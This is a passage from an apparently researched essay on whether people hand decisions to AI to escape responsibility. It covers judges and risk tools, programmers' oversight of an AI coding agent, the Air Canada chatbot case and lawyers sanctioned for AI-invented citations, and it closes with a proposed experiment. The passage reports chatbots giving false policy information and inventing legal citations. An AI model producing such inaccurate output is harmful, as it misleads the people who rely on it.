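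This is good evidence that people follow recommendations for reasons other than what they learn from them. It is weaker evidence that they do so to protect themselves from blame, because Albright did not measure how much criticism judges expected. Judges may have felt a duty to do what the legislature wanted, or taken the recommendation as a considered view of how much risk the state should accept. Following it also meant they did not have to give a reason, although that took only a few words. Albright supports the blame explanation with anecdotes, such as judges in New York who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law made them. In the abstract on her employer's website, she says only that the results are consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions", which would include the effort of giving a reason as well as the fear of blame.

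If judges did use the recommendation to protect themselves from blame, they didn't need an opaque system to do it. The Kentucky checklist was much like the points rule in the manager's company, and Albright stresses that it wasn't a black box. Judges heard only the risk level and not the points, but it was clear where the level came from. On her account, judges were protected because the legislature had made the recommendation and would share the blame.

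Many judges declined the protection. Even after the 15-point increase from 31 per cent, defendants in more than half of low- and moderate-risk cases still had to post money or stay in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on similar reforms in Kentucky and Virginia reports little or no effect on incarceration, and large differences in how closely judges followed the tools. These findings are compatible with Albright's, because she measured whether judges asked for money. A defendant who can pay goes home either way, so judges can become more lenient without the jail population falling.

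Elections offer another way to see whether judges follow algorithms to protect themselves. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before a vote, judges standing for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that they returned to normal soon afterwards. The algorithm doesn't become more opaque before an election, so the change must come from the judges' circumstances. They may have wanted to be able to say they had followed the recommendation, or they may just have wanted to look tough on crime. If they wanted to protect themselves, they should also have become more willing to follow recommendations to release people, whereas wanting to look tough should have made them less willing.

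The extra scrutiny made little difference to how often defendants missed court or were arrested again, so by that measure it didn't lead to better decisions. Accountability made people more careful in Skitka and colleagues' laboratory study. But a judge facing an election answers mainly to voters, who may notice one released defendant who commits a violent crime but not the people the judge detained unnecessarily.

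### Programmers who let an AI agent run

Usage records can show whether people hand over more as they get to know a system. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs computer code. Users can approve each action beforehand or have actions approved automatically, and they can interrupt the tool while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's other services for developers.

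Experienced users let the agent act without approval more often, but they also interrupted it more. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. In the study's text, as republished in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 per cent. Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from checking each step in advance to letting it work and stepping in when something seems wrong.

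If that is right, users hand over more over time because of what they have learned about the agent's competence. Someone with 750 sessions can't see into the language model any better than a beginner can, but she has seen which of its programs ran and which didn't. According to a later study by Anthropic, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so they have plenty of opportunity to find out how good it is. This explanation runs against the bolder reading, that people hand over most when they know least about a system's competence. On that reading, beginners should think most highly of the agent because they have the least evidence to the contrary, but they are the ones who check every step.

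The length of the agent's uninterrupted work is further evidence of this. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of Anthropic's findings reposted by CFA UK, reports that in the longest-running sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Because the increase was smooth across new model releases, Anthropic suggests that better models weren't the only cause. People were perhaps also becoming willing to use more of what the existing models could already do.

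The figures have other possible explanations. People who dislike the agent stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions aren't typical of everyone who started. If 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically from the first day, and all 20 stay but only 30 of the other 80 do, automatic approval will rise from 20 to 40 per cent without anybody changing their behaviour. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

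Saving effort is just as plausible an explanation. According to Resilient Cyber, users approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests, so a user who reads each one will find that reading almost never changes her decision. She may stop because she has learned that the agent is reliable, or because she is tired of pressing a button. These reasons are hard to tell apart, since an unreliable agent would have given her a reason to keep reading.

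More frequent interruptions don't necessarily mean that experienced users watch more closely, either. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so they don't need to interrupt. If the agent also works longer per turn when it doesn't have to wait for approval, users have more time to interrupt it, and the rate per turn could nearly double even if they interrupted no more often per minute of work.

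These records can't show whether anyone uses Claude Code to feel less responsible, because Anthropic observed what users did, not how they felt. A programmer usually wants working code, and faulty code will be her problem whoever wrote it, so she has much less reason to avoid the decision than a manager choosing whom to lay off. The evidence suggests that people tend to hand over more as they learn how competent a system is. It doesn't show what they do when they can't find out, as with a manager who could use a layoff system 750 times and still not know whether it chose well.

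### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

Usage records don't show what people were thinking, so Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 office and other knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. According to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), all of them used AI tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week. The participants described 936 occasions on which they had used AI at work, about three each.

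People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. This fits the experiments with bread-shop managers, who seemed to rely on an algorithm when they had lost confidence in themselves. This pattern could also result from honest trust, since someone who thinks the AI does a task well has a good reason to check its work less, and may be right to.

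The survey can't show that confidence makes people think less. People who skip checking see fewer of the AI's mistakes, which could keep their confidence high. The participants also described their own thinking, and people who believe they used AI sensibly will probably remember being careful. The pattern would also look the same whether people honestly trusted the AI or believed in it because they wanted to.

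Participants' comments give some idea of their motives. According to Teaching CS, a newsletter that summarises the paper, people thought critically mainly because they cared about the quality of their work, wanted to develop their skills, or feared bad consequences such as getting fired. The main obstacles were not knowing the AI's limitations, lacking motivation, and being unable to improve on its output. Low motivation suggests that people were saving effort, and ignorance of the AI's limitations suggests an honest mistake. The fear of getting fired made people check more, so they apparently didn't expect their employers to accept the AI as an excuse.

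If the manager doesn't know how to draw up a better list, she may see no point in reading the files, even if she doubts the system's choices. She would then follow a system she doesn't particularly trust, without trying to avoid responsibility.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Court cases show how people and companies explain themselves after an AI system makes a mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a man asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot suggested that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's staff later told him that the airline didn't allow this.

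Air Canada argued that it couldn't be held liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission" (passage included in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among lawyers; Daly, 2024). According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, the tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages.

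The phrase about a separate legal entity is the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's argument, although people often cite the case as one in which a company blamed its AI. The airline's own argument did not depend on the chatbot being opaque. It also covered human representatives, so the airline could have used it to disown a mistake by someone in its call centre.

Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* reports that the chatbot's answer linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted it. Air Canada could easily have found the error by asking the chatbot about bereavement fares and comparing its answer with that page.

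The case also provides little evidence for Latsis and his co-author's suggestion that organisations adopt AI to avoid blame. Air Canada may have adopted its chatbot because it was a cheap way to answer questions, and thought of disclaiming responsibility only when a customer made a claim.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers who use AI to write briefs have repeatedly cited court decisions that don't exist. In one case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*, a lawyer admitted that ChatGPT had produced seven invented citations in her brief and said she hadn't intended to mislead anyone. The Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, penalised her anyway, calling her conduct reckless because she had failed to confirm that the cases existed and supported the points she cited them for.

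A lawyer can usually find out in a few minutes whether a decision exists. ChatGPT is opaque, but anyone could still have looked up the seven citations. So even if people do shift blame onto AI in such cases, they can do it when the output is easy to check.

She may not have been shifting blame, though. She had to explain to the court where the citations came from, and the true answer was ChatGPT. Her failure to check also looks more like misplaced trust or haste than an attempt to avoid responsibility. Checking is so much less trouble than a penalty that a lawyer who skips it probably hasn't thought about the risk or assumes there is none.

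Another lawyer seems to have tried to hide that she used AI instead of blaming it. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, found that she had used AI to write most or all of a reply brief, hadn't verified the result, and wasn't forthcoming when the court asked her to explain. *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the brief contained 21 errors and that the court called her answers evasive and misleading. Dvorak and colleagues' participants also slightly preferred to delegate when nobody could tell. People can't blame AI while hiding that they used it, and a lawyer who expects the court to disapprove of AI has a reason to hide her use of it.

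Lawyers can also shift responsibility to a colleague who used the AI. In a case described in Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, one lawyer had used ChatGPT while his mother and aunt were dying in hospital, and the others who signed the briefs said they had nothing to do with the false citations. The judge accepted that they hadn't known, but held that everyone who signed had a "nondelegable duty" to make reasonable inquiries before signing.

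Even people with a strong interest in finding such errors can miss them. The ABA Journal describes a case in which the opposing lawyers apparently noticed the invented citations only when the court raised the matter. They had nothing to gain from trusting the other side's brief, and exposing a false citation would have helped them win. If they also failed to check, then failing to check doesn't by itself show that someone wants to shed responsibility.

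These cases show that some people blame an AI system when they are in trouble, but not how common this is. They leave out lawyers who checked the AI's citations, and those who didn't check but were lucky. Fifty excuses a year would be a large share if 60 lawyers had relied on AI without checking, but a tiny share if 60,000 had. People facing a penalty also have an unusually strong reason to offer any excuse they can.

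Courts have consistently held lawyers responsible for checking AI-generated work. In July 2026, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $1,500 and held that lawyers must personally verify every authority they cite, as Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026) reports. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes an April 2026 Sixth Circuit ruling that the duty applies "no matter the tools attorneys use". Lawyers who know about these rulings can't expect using ChatGPT to excuse them in court, but it might still make them feel less responsible.

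A lawyer who relies on ChatGPT has no institution that told her to trust it. A judge in Kentucky, however, could point to a recommendation from her own legislature, and the manager could similarly point to her company, which gave her the layoff system to use. An employment tribunal could still hold the company responsible for the choice of whom to dismiss, whatever software it used.

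## A study design that would test the claim

At the end of their article, Hüholt and Szech suggest experiments in which researchers tell people how the AI makes its decisions, or explicitly trace outcomes back to whoever delegated. One experiment could do both. To test the claim, it would also have to vary whether people know how good the AI is, using a task in which "good" has a clear meaning.

### The decision and the delegates

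The study needs a decision that hurts somebody, because otherwise participants have no responsibility to hand over. The decision also needs a right answer so that researchers can measure the AI's accuracy. Donation and layoff decisions are unsuitable because they have no agreed right answer, and reporting die rolls is unsuitable because it takes no skill.

An experiment modeled on a layoff would meet both conditions. Suppose pairs of people have copied handwritten forms into a computer, and one person in each pair must lose a $5 bonus. A new participant reads the first half of both people's work and decides who loses it, knowing that the bonus should go to the more careful worker. The right choice is the person who made more mistakes in the second half, which she can't see. Her own pay doesn't depend on her choice.

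Suppose also that participants choose correctly for 70 per cent of pairs and the AI for 65 per cent. Every group has the same AI, but the groups differ in what participants learn about it and in what happens afterwards.

| What varies | Half of the participants | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Read a page on how the AI weighs different kinds of mistake | Read an equally long page on how the copying job worked |
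| Track record | Learn that the AI was right about 130 of 200 earlier pairs | Learn only that systems of this kind are right 50 to 80 per cent of the time |
| Tracing | The person who loses the bonus learns the participant's first name and whether she delegated, and can send her a reply | The person who loses the bonus learns only the result |

The researchers should tell all participants that a coin toss determined what they would see. Otherwise, people may take a missing record as a bad sign. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI* that AI suppliers have an incentive to reveal favourable information and hide the rest.

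Participants who don't see the record also need to be told that the range for the AI's accuracy is 50 to 80 per cent. If people know nothing about an AI, a guess that it is right 85 per cent of the time may be wrong, but it isn't clearly biased. Jessica Hullman, in a blog post about a paper she wrote with Alex Kale and Jason Hartline, reports that only 6 of 35 studies claiming to find biased decisions gave participants enough information to work out the best decision.

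Some participants could delegate to a person instead of the AI. The researchers would describe her in the same words, with the same record of 130 out of 200 and a page of the same length about how she judges the work. They would have to find someone with that record, and judging 200 pairs at a minute each would take her more than three hours. They would need this comparison to tell whether hiding a record makes AI in particular more attractive or has the same effect for any delegate. *AI & Delegation and Source Labelling* (2026), a registered experiment on financial advice, similarly varies the stated source of the advice.

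### Removing the saved effort

Every participant would read the work and record her own choice before learning that she could replace it with the delegate's, so delegating would not save her any time or effort.

Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026) tried this order in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, where participants could pay a fee to delegate investment choices to an earlier participant. When people could delegate only after doing the task themselves, they delegated about 7 percentage points less often, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Most of the delegation therefore remained. The new experiment would still need a group that can delegate before reading anything, to show how much effort matters in this task.

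In one of Freer and colleagues' tasks, participants chose between two bets on a coin toss that offered the same prizes, with heads and tails swapped, so no expert could improve on a random choice. Yet in the groups that saw no information about earlier participants' earnings, 54 per cent agreed to pay 10 pence to delegate the choice, and 44 per cent agreed to pay £1. Freer and colleagues attribute this to "blame shifting", which they define broadly enough to include any reluctance to decide. Because so many people delegated a choice that couldn't matter, a high rate of delegation is weak evidence of their motives, and the test has to compare rates between groups.

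### What to measure

The main measure would be the share of participants who replace their own choice with the AI delegate's. The researchers would also ask everyone how often the delegate is right, and pay $1 for an answer within three percentage points of the truth. A random half would answer before learning that they could delegate, so they would have no reason yet to justify delegating. If the other half gave higher estimates on average, the opportunity to delegate would have raised their opinion of the delegate.

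An inaccurate guess about the quality of AI systems doesn't by itself show that people want to escape responsibility. Erlei and colleagues asked participants how many of ten AI systems were low-quality. Participants guessed too many when the true number was three and too few when it was six or nine, and they hardly improved with experience. They were predicting things like whether a hotel review was fake, so they had little responsibility to escape.

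Participants without the record would then receive an unexpected offer to see it. Chan (2025), in *Value of AI Explanations*, registered a method for measuring what people would pay for this kind of information. Each person names the most she would pay, and a computer draws a price at random. She buys at that price if it is no higher than her figure, so she has no reason to misstate what the information is worth to her. The new experiment should allow negative figures, because some people might want to be paid to look.

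Chan planned to show an explanation to some people before their final decision and to others only afterwards, with 250 people in each of four groups. The new experiment could similarly let half of the participants change their minds about delegating after they see the record. Someone who is merely curious would pay the same to see the record either way. Someone who wants the best decision would pay more if she could still act on what she learned. Someone protecting an excuse would pay less in that case, because she would feel pressure to take the decision back if the record were poor.

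A low price could also mean that a participant doesn't see how the record would help her, as happened with explanations in Chan's loan experiment. To allow for this, a random half of the participants should first work through an example.

Finally, participants would rate their responsibility using Hüholt and Szech's three statements, and predict how angry the person who lost the bonus would be. The researchers should average the ratings over everyone in a group, including those who kept the decision.

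### Choosing between two equally good delegates

A simpler experiment would offer participants two AI systems that are both right 65 per cent of the time. Participants would know only that each system is right 50 to 80 per cent of the time, and that a coin toss decided which one comes with its track record. A participant who picks the system with the record sees it before choosing whether to delegate or decide for herself. If she picks the other system, she has the same two options but never sees a record.

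Someone who cares only about the quality of the decision should pick the system with the record, because she can make the decision herself if the record is poor, and the system without a record has no advantage to make up for the missing information. In the earlier worked example, this strategy is worth about 7.2 on average, compared with 7 for deciding alone and 6.5 for delegating without checking the record.

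Some people would still pick the system without a record because they are indifferent or don't want to read another number. A small reward for picking the other system would get most of them to switch. The researchers should also run a version in which the two workers are fictional and nobody loses a bonus. If people want to avoid responsibility, more of them should pick the system without a record when a real person loses $5. If 20 per cent pick it in the fictional version, about 1,100 people per group would be enough to detect a rise to 25 per cent.

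This experiment would also test whether people who skip explanations would prefer a system that doesn't give any, a question Chan's loan experiment left open.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations make different predictions for an AI with a mediocre record.

| Explanation | Effect of hiding the record on delegation | Guesses about a hidden record | Effect of hiding the record when the outcome is traceable | Choice between two equally good systems |
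|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest trust | A rise if people expected better than 65 per cent, a fall if they expected worse | The same before and after people learn they can delegate | The same as without tracing | The one with a record |
| Saved effort | None, since delegation depends on how long deciding takes | The same before and after | None | Whichever takes less time |
| Caution | A fall | The same before and after, perhaps low | A larger fall | The one with a record |
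| Responsibility shedding | A rise | Higher after people learn they can delegate | A larger rise | More often the one without a record, if somebody gets hurt |

People might delegate more to an AI when its mediocre record is hidden, either because they sincerely expect a better record or because they want to shed responsibility. Only the second explanation predicts that the increase will be larger when people bear more responsibility, and that their guesses about the record will change once they have something to justify.

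Making the outcome traceable increases the participant's responsibility, but it could also make delegating less useful as an escape, because the person who lost the bonus learns that the participant left the choice to a machine. Traceability might therefore raise or lower delegation overall. The test of the claim is whether hiding the record raises delegation more when the outcome is traceable than when it is not. The participants' predictions of anger would help to explain the result, since those who expect delegating to make the other person angrier would not expect it to spare them public blame.

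The study can also test why people delegate by varying whether they are told how the AI chooses. If they delegate because they can't foresee whom it will pick, hiding the method should raise delegation even when they know the AI's record. But hiding it should matter only if it changes their guesses about the AI's competence, and only by that much, if they delegate because they can overrate the AI.

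### How many people the experiment needs

The effects may be small. Real consequences raised delegation to Hüholt and Szech's AI from 25.92 to 29.74 per cent, and hiding a record might have an effect of similar size. The number of people needed in each of two groups to detect a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

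The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The expression in square brackets measures how much individual choices vary, and equals 0.401 for rates of 0.2974 and 0.2592. The squared difference between the rates is 0.00146, so *n* is 7.85 × 0.401 / 0.00146, or about 2,160 people per group.

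| People per group | Chance of detecting a rise from 25.92 to 29.74 per cent | Smallest rise from 25.92 per cent detectable with 80 per cent power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 26 points |
| 200 | 14% | 13 points |
| 1,210 | 56% | 5 points |
| 2,160 | 80% | 3.8 points |

The group size in the third row is roughly that of Hüholt and Szech's second study. Even if the true difference were the one they found, a repeat of the same size would fail to detect it almost half the time.

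Testing the key prediction takes more people because it concerns an interaction, a difference between two differences. The researchers would measure how much hiding the record raises delegation with and without tracing, then subtract one figure from the other. The result carries the random error of four groups instead of two, which doubles the number of people needed in each group. An interaction of 3.8 points therefore takes about 4,300 people in each of four groups, or about 17,000 in total. At the hourly rate Erlei and colleagues paid, a ten-minute experiment of that size would cost about £30,000 in participants' pay.

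Those 17,000 people would all delegate to the AI, and they could be split evenly between the explained and unexplained methods without adding anyone. But showing that the interaction is 3.8 points larger for an AI than for a human delegate would take about 69,000 people. The choice between two equally good systems is much cheaper to test, so it would make sense to start there and run the full design only if people sometimes prefer the system without a record.

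People who delegate once tend to do so again, so several decisions from one person provide less information than single decisions from several people. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.5, asking each person for ten decisions would reduce the number of people needed from 17,000 to about 9,500. Opinions formed during one decision can also influence the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju ran a preregistered experiment with 240 people and 7,200 trials to examine how beliefs about one AI system carry over between tasks and affect delegation.

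Because of these numbers, small studies that find no effect prove little. Erlei and colleagues' experiment is one of the closest to the proposed design, since it varied whether people knew how accurate the AI systems were. Its 330 participants made 30 predictions each and could hand any of them to one of ten AI systems. When only three of the ten were bad, showing people the systems' accuracy cut the share of delegated predictions that went to a bad one from 32.1 to 5.5 per cent. But it did not detectably change how often people delegated.

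Most of the groups had only 50 people. Even in the most precise comparison, someone who would otherwise delegate half of her predictions might delegate anywhere from 36 to 58 per cent of them after seeing the accuracy figures (a rough 95 per cent confidence interval). That range easily includes an effect of 3.8 points in either direction. Köbis and colleagues' finding that vaguer controls did not attract more people has the same problem, since their groups had about 200 people each.

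Better information can also improve how people delegate without changing how often they do. In *On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior* (2024), people and an AI achieved better combined results when the people received contextual information before deciding which cases to hand over. Researchers should therefore report the rate of delegation and the quality of the resulting decisions separately.

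### A field version

An experiment about $5 bonuses can't show what managers do with their own staff. Layoffs are too rare for a field study, but many managers regularly decide who works unpopular shifts. Suppose a company has 200 teams, and each manager can draw up the weekend roster herself or let an AI system do it. The company then introduces a tool that shows how past rosters turned out, which cuts the time needed to check the system from an hour to five minutes. It gives the tool to 50 more randomly chosen teams each month until all 200 have it.

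Each month, the researchers would compare teams that have just received the tool with teams still waiting. If the first group's delegation rate falls from 40 to 34 per cent while the second group's rises from 40 to 43, the estimated effect is a fall of 9 percentage points. If people delegate to shed responsibility and the system's record is mediocre, the fall should be larger for the Christmas roster, which hurts people more, than for an ordinary weekend.

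This design has several weak points:

- If the tool shows that the system is good, managers may honestly delegate more. The researchers would need to know how good the system is in each team, and to look separately at teams where it does poorly.
- Easier checking also makes it less work to use the system responsibly. A conscientious manager who used to draw up the roster herself because checking took an hour might start to delegate.
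- Managers may suspect that the company introduced the tool to keep an eye on them. They would then be reacting to scrutiny rather than to easier checking.
- Managers talk to each other, so those still waiting may hear how the system performs. This would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is.
- Decisions within a team resemble each other. If 200 teams make 20 decisions each and the correlation within a team is 0.3, the 4,000 decisions provide about as much information as 600 independent ones. Comparing each team with its own past would recover some of the lost precision, but probably not enough to detect an effect of 3.8 points.

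The company must also randomize the order in which teams get the tool. If managers could ask for it early, those who most wanted to check the system would get it first, and they might have delegated differently even without it.

### Results that would count against the claim

If hiding a mediocre record did not raise delegation even when the outcome was traceable, that would count against the bolder reading of Hüholt and Szech's suggestion, which is that people welcome the chance to overrate the AI. Such a result would mean little unless the experiment were large. With 4,300 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the interaction would extend about 2.7 points either side of the estimate. An estimate near zero would therefore rule out an interaction of 3.8 points, but not one of 1 or 2.

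If delegation rose by the same amount with and without tracing, and people's guesses about the AI did not depend on whether they knew they could delegate, that would also count against responsibility shedding. The rise would then come from people expecting too much of the AI. If almost everyone picked the system with a record when a real person stood to lose $5, it would be hard to argue that people are drawn to systems they can't check.

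If hiding the record increased delegation to a human as much as to an AI, people would be using uncertainty about a delegate's competence to escape responsibility, but the claim would be wrong to single out AI. If people delegated more but felt just as responsible and expected just as much anger, they would have handed over the decision but not the responsibility for it.

This design is less suited to refuting the modest reading, on which ignorance only spares people the embarrassment of using a bad system. Few people would be embarrassed to use an AI that is right 65 per cent of the time when they manage 70 themselves. To test the modest reading, the researchers would need to add groups whose AI is right only 52 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and tell everyone who isn't shown a record that accuracy can be that low. If people who saw the 52 per cent record delegated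 as often as people who saw no record, the modest reading would fail too.
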